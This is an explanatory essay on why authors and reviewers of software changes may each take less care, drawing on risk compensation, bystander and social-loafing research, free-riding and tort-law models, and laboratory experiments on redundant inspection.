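# Risk compensation and diffusion of responsibility between the author and the approver of a change

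## What a second person is supposed to add to a production change

Code review means that someone other than the author examines an edit to a software system, usually before the edit takes effect. Many organisations require a second person to approve any change before it goes into production, the running system that customers use. They expect two people to let fewer faults through than one. But the rule can reduce its own benefit if the author takes less care because a reviewer will check the change, and the reviewer checks it less carefully because the author has presumably tested it. Economists and psychologists studied similar tendencies in drivers and bystanders long before anyone applied the ideas to software. The question has become more pressing now that the author may be an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task by itself.

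### One change, from author to production

Suppose an online shop decides to make delivery free on orders over 50 euros, and an engineer has to add the rule to the shop's program. The program is text, kept in files that the whole team shares. The engineer makes a separate copy to work in (a branch) and adds a few lines that set the delivery charge to zero when the order total is over 50 euros. Those lines are the change. A change can also be an edit to a setting or to stored data, with no program text.

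The author tests a 60-euro order, sees free delivery, and stops there. Nobody has tested a 60-euro order with a 15-euro voucher. The new code checks the total before the discount, so a customer who uses that voucher will get free delivery on a 45-euro purchase.

Next the author opens a pull request. *About pull requests*, a help page from the widely used code-hosting service GitHub, defines this as a proposal to merge changes from one branch into another. Its page shows the author's description, the changed lines, the results of automated checks, and anything still blocking the merge, such as a missing review. The reviewer reads the changed lines, comments on some of them, perhaps asks for a revision, and approves. The author then merges the branch into the shared code, and the shop's servers begin to run it.

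The author and the reviewer could each rely on the other. The author could have thought about vouchers, but could also assume that the reviewer, who knows that part of the program well, would surely notice a problem. The reviewer could have run the new code with a voucher, but the lines were tidy, the automated checks had passed (none of them covered vouchers), and the description mentioned a test. A reviewer can't tell from the changed lines what the author tried. The result is an escaped fault, one that gets past both people and reaches production.

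*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), a paper on low-quality machine-generated contributions, places the duty to test on the author, who should verify the work before asking for a review. Otherwise the verification falls to the reviewer, whose time and expertise are limited. In the delivery example, the reviewer could not easily tell whether the author had verified the contribution.

### What an approval asserts

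In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised the code inspection, a structured procedure in which authors and reviewers sat in one room and searched for defects. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the lighter practice that replaced it in most organisations, using Google as its case. Google requires code review, typically by one reviewer, and its developers commit about 20,000 changes on an average workday.

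In its published account of the review process, Google explains that an engineer who approves a change by marking it "looks good to me" is vouching that the code does what it is supposed to do and that other people can understand it. The owner of that part of the codebase and someone qualified in the programming language's style must also approve the change, though in most reviews one person fills all three roles. Reviewers typically look at whether a change has proper testing. This is a weaker check than trying the change out, and it leaves room for the assumption that caused the failure in the delivery example.

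Organizations differ in how strictly they enforce approval. Microsoft's tool, as Sadowski and colleagues describe it, recorded who had signed off but did not stop an author from going ahead without approval. The Chromium browser project merged a change only after explicit approval and an automated check that it did not break the build. Google's *Critique*, a chapter on the company's review tool, describes an exception for emergencies, in which an author can force a change in and have it reviewed afterwards.

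SLSA's *Source*, part of a security standard for how organisations produce software, makes the rule a formal requirement. At its highest level, two "trusted persons", defined as humans, must agree to every change on a protected branch. They may be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final version, so any edit made during the review needs review as well. The standard's stated aims are to make malicious changes harder to slip in and the code more likely to reflect what the organisation intended.

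People want code review to do more than catch faults. Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied teams at Microsoft and found that defects were the main motive for review, yet reviews dealt with defects less than people expected. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) lists other benefits that practitioners report, including knowledge sharing, shared ownership and informal mentoring. A review that finds nothing wrong may therefore still be worth doing, but as a safeguard for production, review has to be judged by the faults it stops.

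### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose the author, checking the finished work, finds 70% of the faults in it, and the reviewer also finds 70% of whatever faults are there. Of 100 faults the author catches 70 and misses 30. The reviewer catches 21 of those 30, and nine escape. Together they have found

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, or 91%.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses the same figures for people who inspect one after the other and adds that a third independent inspector would raise the total to 97.3%. In general, *n* people who each independently find a share *p* of the faults together find 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of them.

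The word "independent" involves two assumptions. The first is that the faults the author misses are no harder for the reviewer to find than the rest. The voucher fault probably breaks this assumption, since it is easy to overlook for anyone thinking about order totals. The second, which is the one at issue here, is that *neither person changes their effort because the other exists*. Cymek notes that people who work redundantly usually know that someone else is doing the task too, and that this knowledge can change what they do. It can even improve their work. People sometimes try harder in company on simple, well-practised tasks (social facilitation), or make up for a partner who performs badly (social compensation). The 91% figure assumes that both people behave exactly as they would alone, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

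The formula also treats the author only as a checker, but the number of faults also depends on how carefully the author works. If haste doubles the faults in a change from 100 to 200, the same 91% detection rate lets 18 through instead of nine.

### Why either person might take less care

**Risk compensation** means taking less care because one believes a protection is in place. The best-known source is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 article, *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. In the 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices, but Peltzman found no fall in deaths. He argued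 that protected drivers drove less carefully, and his data over time suggested that the regulations saved some car occupants' lives but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

Later studies cast doubt on the size of that effect. *Critical Analysis of Peltzman's Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* reworked the model and found that regulation had reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the devices' direct benefit far outweighed it. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the magnitude. Similarly, in code review, an author might well relax a little because a reviewer follows, but the review rule could still prevent most of the faults it is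 meant to prevent.

**Diffusion of responsibility** means feeling less responsible for an outcome because others share the responsibility. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one of them, after mentioning a tendency to seizures, later began to stammer, choke and plead for help. The voice cut off after about two minutes. By then, 85% of the students who believed that they alone could hear it had left their rooms to report the emergency, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person could hear it and 31% of those who believed four others could. The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students.

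Darley and Latané calculated the victim's chance of getting help with the same formula as the two-person rule. With their percentages, two bystanders who each act 62% of the time give a chance of 1 − 0.38², or about 86%, and five who each act 31% of the time give about 84%. The extra bystanders had added practically nothing by the end of the fit to the 85% chance of help from one person alone, and in the first minute five were considerably worse than one.

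Darley and Latané inferred felt responsibility from who reported the emergency and how fast, rather than measuring it. The students said afterwards that the presence of others had made no difference to them. One of the reasons Darley and Latané offered for inaction closely fits the reviewer's position, namely that a person who cannot see what the others are doing can assume somebody has already dealt with the problem.

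*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports a test of one form of diffusion of responsibility in code review at Meta. Authors there can ask a whole team for a review, and each member may then leave it to the others. When Meta also assigned one named person, time in review fell by 11.6%. This result concerns diffusion among possible reviewers and its effect on speed. It doesn't show whether an author and a reviewer diffuse responsibility between them, or whether more faults escape when they do.

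**Social loafing** means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked students to shout as loudly as they could, and groups produced much less noise than the sum of their members' solo shouts. Poor coordination could have caused part of that gap, since voices might be out of step or cancel each other. So in a second experiment, students wore blindfolds and headphones that played loud noise, and on some trials they shouted alone while believing they were shouting with others. They shouted at 82% of their solo intensity when they believed they had one partner, and at 74% when they believed they had five. Poor coordination could not explain that drop, because each student was actually shouting alone.

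Latané and colleagues suspected that people loaf when nobody can tell who contributed what, and proposed making individual contributions identifiable. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) later found support for this in pairs who monitored an automated system. A pull request records who wrote a change and who approved it, but an approval looks the same whether the review took a minute or an hour.

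The three ideas overlap, and writers on code review can easily confuse them. Risk compensation concerns a belief about protection, which need not come from a person. An author can rely on automated checks as a driver relies on a seat belt. Diffusion of responsibility concerns what someone feels answerable for. Social loafing concerns effort, whatever the reason it changes, and researchers measure it by comparing work done alone with work done together. A reviewer who feels fully responsible for a change but reads it quickly because they trust the author's testing has reduced their effort without any diffusion of responsibility.

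### The force that pushes the other way

An author who knows that a colleague will read the change knows they may have to answer awkward questions about it. This expectation of having to explain or answer for one's work is called accountability. According to Google, having to send a change for review makes authors take a little extra care, whereas many would otherwise put off writing the tests. Google bases this claim on its own experience and offers no measurements.

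Psychology research gives conditional support to the idea that people think more carefully when they expect to justify themselves to someone else. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), 325 people wrote down their thoughts on issues such as capital punishment. Some wrote anonymously, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views they either knew or did not know. People who knew the other participant's views shifted their own towards them. People who did not know those views thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections, but only if they had not yet committed to a position. Those who had committed spent their effort defending their position.

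If the pattern carries over to code, an author who cannot predict the reviewer's questions has good reason to test the voucher, while one who knows that the reviewer cares mostly about tidy naming will tidy the names. Once the pull request is open, the author may respond to a question about vouchers by defending the code before testing it. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) review research on when accountability weakens biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

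Whether the reviewer is a person may also matter. Engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) treated accountability to human peers as a norm that united the team, but when a language model reviewed their code, they held themselves mainly to their own professional standards.

### What would count as evidence

Risk compensation predicts that an author who expects a review will submit a worse change, while accountability predicts a better one. To test these predictions, a researcher has to vary whether authors expect a review and then record, before any reviewer sees the change, how many faults it contains, which tests the author wrote, and whether the author ran it. Counts of faults that reach production cannot show which prediction is right, because they depend on the reviewer's care as well as the author's. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes in a company's records cannot show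 this either, because teams tend to skip review for trivial changes.

To test the reviewer's half of the claim, a researcher has to keep the change the same and vary what reviewers believe about it. The researcher, who knows where the faults are, tells one group that the author has tested the change thoroughly and tells another group nothing. The researcher then records how long each group looks, whether anyone runs the code, and what they find. Interviews in which reviewers admit to assuming that the author has tested are evidence of the assumption but weak evidence of how much effort they make. Shorter reviews don't establish the claim by themselves either, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the tests may sensibly look elsewhere. The claim is supported only if the reviewers who were told about the testing find fewer of the faults.

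Cymek's experiments come close to this design. Participants searched images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair, and Cymek recorded the time they spent, the area they covered and the targets they found. First inspectors stand in for authors and second inspectors for reviewers, and each group can be compared with the people who worked alone. The match is looser for authors because, unlike first inspectors, they are looking for faults in their own work.

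## How much care each side can drop before review stops helping

### A model of escaped faults

The number of faults that reach production depends on how many the author sends to review and what share of them the reviewer misses. Call the author's fault rate *a*, counted in faults per 100 changes, and the reviewer's miss rate *m*. The number of escaped faults per 100 changes is then

*E* = *a* × *m*.

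The author's own testing is already part of *a*, because a fault that the author finds and fixes never gets as far as the reviewer. (If an AI agent writes the change, a check by the person who set it to work adds a third factor to the product.)

Suppose that an author who expects no review leaves 10 faults in every 100 changes, and all 10 reach production. A reviewer who catches 60% of them lets 4 through. If the author becomes less careful and leaves 15 faults, and the reviewer catches only 40%, 9 reach production, so 100 reviews have prevented one fault. If the author leaves 20, 12 reach production, which is 2 more than with no review.

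| | Faults sent to review | Share the reviewer catches | Faults caught | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | none | 0 | 10 |
| Neither slackens | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Only the author slackens | 15 | 60% | 9 | 6 |
| Only the reviewer slackens | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| Both slacken | 15 | 40% | 6 | 9 |
| The author slackens further | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |

Review breaks even when *a* × *m* equals the author's fault rate without review, *a*₀. Dividing both sides by *a*₀ × *m* gives

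*a* / *a*₀ = 1 / *m*.

The author's fault rate can therefore rise by a factor of one divided by the miss rate before review stops helping. If the reviewer misses 40% of faults, that factor is 2.5, so the author could go from 10 faults to 25. If the reviewer misses 60%, the factor is about 1.7, and the limit is just under 17 faults. To cancel the work of a good reviewer, an author would have to slacken far more than Crandall and Graham's drivers did. The danger is greater when both people slacken, because a higher miss rate reduces how far the author's fault rate can rise before review stops helping.

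A reviewer whose catch rate falls from 90% to 80% still looks very good but lets through twice as many faults. If the reviewer had stayed at 90%, the author would have to make twice as many mistakes to do the same damage.

Counting the faults that reviewers catch can mislead even more. In the last row of the table, the reviewer catches 8 faults, compared with 6 when neither person slackens. A manager who judged review by that number would think it had improved, although three times as many faults now reach production. The right comparison is with *a*₀, the fault rate of an author who expects no review, which a team that reviews everything never observes.

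The model assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of faults regardless of their number or kind. Hasty mistakes may be easier to spot than subtle ones, in which case the author's margin is wider than 1/*m*. *a* can also fall. If the prospect of awkward questions cuts the author's faults from 10 to 8, a reviewer who catches 60% lets through only 3.2.

### Who relies on whom

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* adds to the arithmetic an economic reason why either person might slacken. Everyone who depends on a system benefits when it works, but each person bears the whole burden of their own effort, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. The strength of the temptation depends on how the efforts combine, and Varian illustrates three cases with city walls. In the **total effort** case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the **weakest link**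 case, it depends on the lowest stretch, because attackers will come over there. In the **best shot** case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

Author and reviewer fit the total-effort case fairly well. Suppose that each hour of the author's care halves the faults in a change, and each hour of the reviewer's care halves the share that the reviewer misses. Then three hours of care leave an eighth of the faults, whether the author spends all three, the reviewer does, or they split them. Only the total hours matter, because the fault rate and the miss rate multiply. The best-shot case fits better for a single fault that one particular test would expose, such as the voucher fault in the delivery example, since a second run of the same test finds nothing new. In Varian's analysis, total effort and best shot have the same outcome. The weakest-link case would fit two authors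 who each write half of a program that fails if either half is wrong.

In the total-effort case a person with effort *x*₁, cost *c*₁ per unit of effort and benefit *v*₁ from a working system keeps adding effort until

*v*₁ × *P*′(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *c*₁,

where *P* is the probability that the system works and *P*′ is the gain in that probability from a little more effort. Only the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ appears in the condition. Each person thus has a total amount of care they want the change to receive, from whatever source, and they supply only what the other leaves undone. Say the author wants three hours in total and the reviewer wants one. If the author spends three, the reviewer already has more than they want and adds nothing. If the reviewer spends one, the author adds two, at which point the reviewer would rather have spent none. The only stable outcome is three hours from the author and none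 from the reviewer. In general, the person with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other one free-rides.

In software, that person will often be the author, who already has the program running, knows what the change was meant to do, and may have to repair it if it breaks. The reviewer has to reconstruct all of this and usually gets little credit for it. On these assumptions the reviewer free-rides, and changes reach production with exactly as much care as they would have had without a review rule. That is still less than the organisation would want, because neither person counts the loss to the other, let alone to the customers.

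The result changes if the author goes first and the reviewer can see how much work the author has done, because the author can then do nothing and leave the job to the reviewer. Suppose that, working alone, the author would spend three hours and the reviewer two. An author who stops at three hours must consider the faults in an unchecked change about as bad as 11.5 hours of work. Three hours of care reduce that to 1.4 hours, for a total of 4.4 hours including the work itself. If the author does nothing and the reviewer spends two hours, a quarter of the faults remain, which the author considers as bad as 2.9 hours of work. The author is better off doing nothing, and twice as many faults escape as if there had been no reviewer. The author gains this way only if the reviewer is careful enough; with a reviewer who would spend just one hour, the figure for doing nothing rises to 5.8 hours, so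 the author does the work.

Varian shows that choosing in turn never gives more reliability than choosing at the same time, and sometimes gives less. When people choose in turn, security is highest if the person with the lower benefit-cost ratio goes first. In code review, the person with the higher ratio often goes first, and the order can't be reversed because nobody can review a change before it is written. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable.

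Reviewers, however, see the automated tests that come with a change but not what the author tried by hand. When effort is hidden, an author gains nothing by being idle, because the reviewer won't notice and step in. Going first then gives the author no advantage, and the two are in effect choosing at the same time. The prediction is therefore that hidden effort favours a reviewer who does less and relies on a careful author, while visible effort favours an author who does less and relies on a careful reviewer.

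### When the second person repairs the first person's carelessness

Courts have faced the same problem in road accidents. In the English case of Davies v. Mann (1842), a wagon ran into a donkey that its owner had carelessly left tethered on a public highway. At the time, a plaintiff whose own negligence contributed to an accident normally recovered nothing, but the donkey's owner won. *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse* (Abraham and White, 2025) traces the doctrine of the **last clear chance** to this case. Under this doctrine, a careless plaintiff who can no longer escape the danger may still recover if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the accident and negligently failed to take it. Most American courts that have considered the question dropped the doctrine once juries could divide the loss in proportion to each side's fault (comparative negligence).

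The doctrine is attractive because once the donkey is in the road, only the driver can save it. But donkey owners also learn from it that drivers must look out for their animals. *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim* (Visscher, 2008) illustrates the problem with a Canadian case in which someone negligently left a truck standing on the highway and another driver hit it. The court held the moving driver liable. Suppose parking elsewhere would have cost the truck's owner €2, getting round the truck safely costs the oncoming driver €5, and a collision costs €100. The driver, who would have to pay for a collision, spends the €5. The owner has saved €2 by being careless, but the two of them together are €3 worse off.

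A Lithuanian court took the other approach in a similar case and held the driver who had left an unlit combine harvester in the road solely liable. Sole liability gives people a good reason not to leave unlit vehicles in the road, but it also gives oncoming drivers less reason to brake, which is wasteful if braking is easy.

Donald Wittman's 1981 article *Optimal Pricing of Sequential Inputs* describes a rule that keeps both incentives. As Visscher explains it, a careless first party pays for the second party's extra precautions and for any loss that still occurs. If the second party fails to take those precautions, the second party pays for the accident. The truck's owner therefore parks properly, because that costs €2 and paying for the driver's detour would cost €5. If the owner parks improperly anyway, the driver still goes around the truck to avoid paying €100 for the accident.

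*Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (Shavell, 1982; journal version 1983) gives a more general condition. Liability rules lead both parties to take the right amount of care provided that they lead the second party to act optimally if and only if the first party did. A careless first party then can't count on the second to make up for its carelessness. Shavell notes that the result may fail in an important extension of the model.

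Wittman's rule has a practical weakness. If the driver gets round the truck, there is no accident and so no loss to sue for. Wittman proposes fining careless acts such as speeding, whether or not they hurt anyone. Where such fines are impossible, Visscher considers comparative negligence a reasonable second best. Under it, the easier it was for the second party to correct the mistake, the larger their share of the loss. Wittman, however, argued that dividing the loss leaves at least one party with too little incentive to take care.

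The parallel with code review is close. Say the author could test a voucher in ten minutes, while the reviewer, who has to set up the program first, would need forty. If the team blames the reviewer for whatever gets through, the author can skip the test to save ten minutes, and a diligent reviewer will spend forty doing it. But the reviewer, unlike the driver of the wagon, can send the change back. The author then has to do the test before the change can go in, so the work returns to the person who can do it faster. This works only if the reviewer notices that the test is missing and returning the change is less trouble than doing the test.

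Reviewers would also be wrong to send everything back. Visscher separates deliberate carelessness from mistakes that a person could avoid only with great difficulty, and from momentary lapses by someone who is usually careful. In the last two cases, it makes sense for the other party to allow for the mistake. Much of what a reviewer contributes is catching such mistakes, where the author never thought of something and more effort might not have helped. The incentive problem arises when the author could easily have run the test but left it to the reviewer.

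*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) models two strangers who can each prevent an accident alone and who know only their own cost of care. If an accident happens, a court puts the whole loss on the one whose cost was lower. Each person takes too little care, because a precaution by either one protects both from liability, but only the person who takes it bears its cost. In the paper's simplest example, costs are spread evenly between zero and the full harm. One of the best arrangements would be for each person to take care whenever it costs less than half the harm, and accidents would then happen 25% of the time. Under the court's rule, people take care only when it costs less than about 38% of the harm, and accidents happen about 38% of the time.

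Splitting the loss equally, regardless of fault, makes this worse. Each person then takes care only when it costs less than a third of the harm, and the accident rate rises to 44%. This is a concern for teams that blame author and reviewer equally for every escaped fault. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that either a fine for failing to take care or a rule that repays the careful party's costs would restore the best attainable outcome. When the parties act in turn, the first mover makes the repayment, much as in Wittman's scheme. Colleagues can coordinate more easily than strangers because they can ask each other who will test the voucher.

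### Whether one's own care decides the outcome

In all these models, people take less care when they expect it to change little. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave this way when something unpleasant is at stake. A person is *pivotal* if their own choice decides the outcome. The researchers offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of a healthy mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, as participants learned afterwards. Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, and all eight died if even one member took the money. In the groups, 58.6% took it, and every mouse died.

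People took the money more often when they thought their choice was less likely to matter. Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when the alternative to €10 was a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled everybody's donation. When the groups played again, knowing how the first round had ended, the share rose to 70.8%, but it hardly changed among people who decided alone.

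In another version, the eight members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. The people who went first are the nearest equivalent to authors. In the first round, 43.3% of them kept the money, not significantly more than among people who decided alone. In the second round, 76.7% did. By then, most of those who had given up the money in the first round had learned that someone who chose later had cancelled the donation anyway.

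These figures don't carry over directly to code review, because in the experiment one bad choice was enough to kill the mice. A good choice therefore mattered only if everyone else also chose well. In code review, a fault escapes only if both the author and the reviewer fail, so each person's care matters only when the other slips. Learning that others had behaved badly discouraged people in the experiment, but learning that a reviewer is careless should make an author more careful. The decline in care between rounds may not happen in code review, or may happen only while everything is going well.

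The escaped-fault model shows how rarely each person's care changes the outcome. Each fault the author removes before review prevents, on average, only *m* faults in production, which is 0.4 if the reviewer catches 60% of faults and 0.1 if the reviewer catches 90%. The reviewer's care makes a difference even less often. If the author leaves 10 faults per 100 changes, at least 90 of those changes would be no worse if the reviewer approved them unread. Each person's care therefore seems to achieve less when their colleague is more competent, even though the rare fault that both miss may be very expensive.

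### What the models leave out

People rely largely on habit instead of weighing the pros and cons of care afresh for every change. An author who always runs the program before asking for a review will probably keep doing so even with a very good reviewer, and a reviewer who is used to approving tidy changes may keep approving them even when the author is careless. The law makes some allowance for this. Visscher reports the reasoning in workplace accident cases that people naturally become less careful in a daily routine, and that the employer should expect it.

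Fatigue breaks the assumption that an hour of care always takes the same effort. A reviewer's tenth change of the day is harder to read well than the first, so the miss rate can rise even if the reviewer isn't relying on the author. More faults also escape when both people tire at once. Suppose the author leaves 5 faults per 100 changes in calm weeks and 15 before a deadline, while the reviewer's miss rate rises from 20% to 60%. If both kinds of week bring the same number of changes, the averages are 10 faults and a 40% miss rate. Multiplying those averages gives 4 escaped faults per 100 changes, but the actual average is 5, because 1 escapes in calm weeks and 9 escape before a deadline.

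**Pride in the work** discourages people from dropping care. Varian's participants gain only a more reliable system from their effort, but an engineer may test a change because sending out untested work is embarrassing, whoever reads it next. Such an engineer keeps testing even when a colleague takes over. In both experiments by Falk and colleagues, about 18% of the group members who were certain their choice could make no difference still gave up the money.

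The most serious omission is wrong beliefs about the other person's effort. In Varian's stable outcomes, everyone judges the others correctly, and one person is idle while another works. In the earlier example, the author would spend three hours alone and the reviewer would spend two. If the author believes the reviewer will spend two hours, and the reviewer believes the author has already spent three, both may spend none. Every fault then escapes, whereas the author alone would have let through one in eight. This is the mutual reliance that critics of review worry about, and it can last only while both people stay mistaken.

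How long that would be depends on what they find out. People in the charity experiment greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome. After a round in which they learned whether anyone in their group had cancelled the donation, their estimates fell but remained far too high. Engineers may get much less feedback, because a fault can take months to surface and nothing in the pull request shows what the author and reviewer each thought the other had done.

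## Experiments in which two people check the same work

The effect of relying on a colleague is easier to see in a laboratory, where researchers can have people do the same checking task alone or with a partner and log every click. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have run many of these experiments.

Some older studies counted only errors. In a flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues (2000), two-person crews were no better than people working alone at noticing problems that the automation failed to report, or at resisting its wrong instructions. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that nobody recorded how much each crew member checked, so social loafing was only one possible explanation.

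### Two people watching the same machine

Cymek and colleagues put 36 people, nearly all students, in charge of a simulated chemical plant. Each participant used mental arithmetic to order supplies, exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order, and supervised an automatic controller. The controller displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To verify the diagnosis and action, the participant had to click on two readings. If the participant did nothing for five seconds, the item disappeared. This caused no harm because the controller never made a mistake in the 48 minutes.

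Some participants believed they were doing all three jobs alone. The experimenters told the others that the person at the next workstation was supervising the same controller, and that an error either of them caught would count for both.

People working alone fully verified 112 of the 144 items on average, while people with a partner verified 85, a statistically significant difference (p = .03). Pairs together verified 125 items, counting any item that at least one partner had verified. This was not significantly more than the 112 that people verified alone.

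People working alone verified 78% of the items, so two people working independently would have verified about 95% (1 − 0.22²), or about 137 items. In the actual pairs, the second person added about 13 items instead of the 25 expected from independent checks. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference between pairs and individuals doesn't prove that pairs had no advantage.

The pairs' advantage also shrank after about the first eight minutes. People with a partner then tended to check less, while people working alone tended to check more. For most of the remaining time, one person covered nearly as much as two.

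Participants with a partner knew they shared the job. Asked whether they were solely responsible for it, they gave a median answer of 1.5 on a four-point scale, compared with 4 for people working alone. Yet the two groups reported similar motivation and felt similarly liable for the result. Darley and Latané's students had likewise denied that the other bystanders affected them.

Earlier experiments on similar simulators found the same drop in individual checking. Domeinski and colleagues reported it in 2007, but their solo participants were so close to the maximum that pairs had almost no room to do better. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, tested 46 people and added a surprise failure of the automation. Participants with a partner checked less than those working alone and were more likely to miss the failure. The effect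 was smaller among participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own monitoring.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports two experiments that compared people monitoring automation alone with people who had a partner. Partnered people who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback after the session performed about as well as people working alone, so their teams did better than one person.

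In theory, a 25% loss is not usually enough to cancel out a second person. If someone working alone finds a share *p* of the failures, and each partner independently finds 0.75*p*, the pair finds

1 − (1 − 0.75*p*)²,

which is more than *p* whenever *p* is below 8/9. So the pairs should have beaten a single person unless the single person found at least 89% of the failures. Either the solo participants were that good, or the partners tended to overlook the same failures, or the pairs had an advantage too small for the experiments to detect.

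Larger groups are more vulnerable to diffusion of responsibility. In an article on nuclear security, Sagan (2004) calculated that if each added person made everyone about 15% less reliable, a crew of two or three would still be more reliable than one person working alone, but a large enough crew would be less reliable.

### One person after the other

In code review, the reviewer starts after the author has finished. Conte and Jacobs (1997) studied people who checked documents for errors in a similar sequence. According to Cymek's summary, people who came after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on the document and missed more errors, while those who came after a less reliable colleague did not.

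Cymek and Manzey (2022) then varied whether the second person could see the first person's results (a nonblinded check) or not (a **blinded check**). Participants again had three tasks in a simulated chemical plant, one of which was quality control. The first person did not reduce their effort in either version, and neither did the second when the check was blinded. When it was nonblinded and the first person's results were almost free of errors, the second person checked less and less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. They did not put the effort they saved into the task for which they alone were responsible. Teams still found more defects than individuals in both versions.

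Those participants were doing several tasks at once. Cymek tested whether the pattern would hold when people had only one, as a radiologist reading mammograms does. In this experiment, participants looked for a target, the letter E, in noisy images that imitated mammograms, and had to ignore the letter F. The images stayed blurred except for a small rectangle that moved with the mouse, so the computer could record which parts each person had uncovered. Each person saw 320 images. Only 32 contained targets, 36 in all, with nine in each quarter of the session. The images appeared four at a time, and the frame around them turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36 to hurry people along.

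Cymek led participants to believe they were working in pairs, but each worked alone. Two people logged in together, and an icon flashed when folders of images supposedly passed between them, but their computers were not connected. Cymek formed the teams afterwards by combining one person's results with another's. The team scores therefore reflect the combined work of two people who each believed they had a partner.

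In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the check was blinded. Cymek had predicted loafing in both positions but found none. First inspectors found 4.47 of the nine targets per quarter, second inspectors 4.10 and people working alone 3.58. The groups did not differ significantly in these counts, in the time they spent or in the area they uncovered. Together, the two inspectors found 6.38 targets (71%), significantly more than one person alone (p < .001). The formula gives about 64% for two independent people who each perform like the solo inspectors. The pairs took about twice as much inspection time as one person and raised more false alarms.

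In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the check was nonblinded, so second inspectors saw red marks that they believed their partner had made, but Cymek had scripted them. The marks correctly identified every target in the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter there were no marks, as if a reliable colleague had become tired or distracted.

| Nonblinded check | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Both inspectors combined |
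|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Share of image uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Targets found in the last quarter (of 9) | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time per image than first inspectors (p = .007), but they did not differ significantly from people working alone. The difference between first inspectors and people working alone was just short of significance (p = .072). The experiment therefore did not establish that second inspectors loafed. It could have missed a modest effect, because Cymek chose the sample size to detect large differences between groups.

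The three groups did not differ significantly in the number of targets they found in the last quarter either. But the first and second inspectors together found almost twice as many as one person alone, a significant difference (p < .001). Overall, the nonblinded teams did about as well as the blinded ones.

Second inspectors raised significantly fewer false alarms than either of the other groups, perhaps because they assumed that unmarked areas were clean. They also uncovered slightly more of each image in the last quarter of the session, while the other groups uncovered less as the session went on. Cymek suspects that the second inspectors had noticed their partner's misses. If so, people can correct their reliance on a colleague, but only when they discover the colleague's mistakes.

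The scripted marks also made the partner unrealistically good, because real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets. Second inspectors might have worked harder if they had seen marks from a partner who missed that many, and Cymek proposes testing this.

### A robot as the first checker

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first inspector with an industrial robot arm called Panda. Participants searched images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, again by moving a small sharp window over a blurred picture. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that the robot had supposedly inspected already, with red marks around the defects. In fact, the robot only moved a camera from board to board, and the researchers had prepared the marks.

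The marks showed every defect in the first three quarters of the session, but only 19 of 24 in the last quarter. The researchers analysed the results of 42 participants. Of the five unmarked defects, people working alone found 4.23 on average, and people working after the robot found 3.30.

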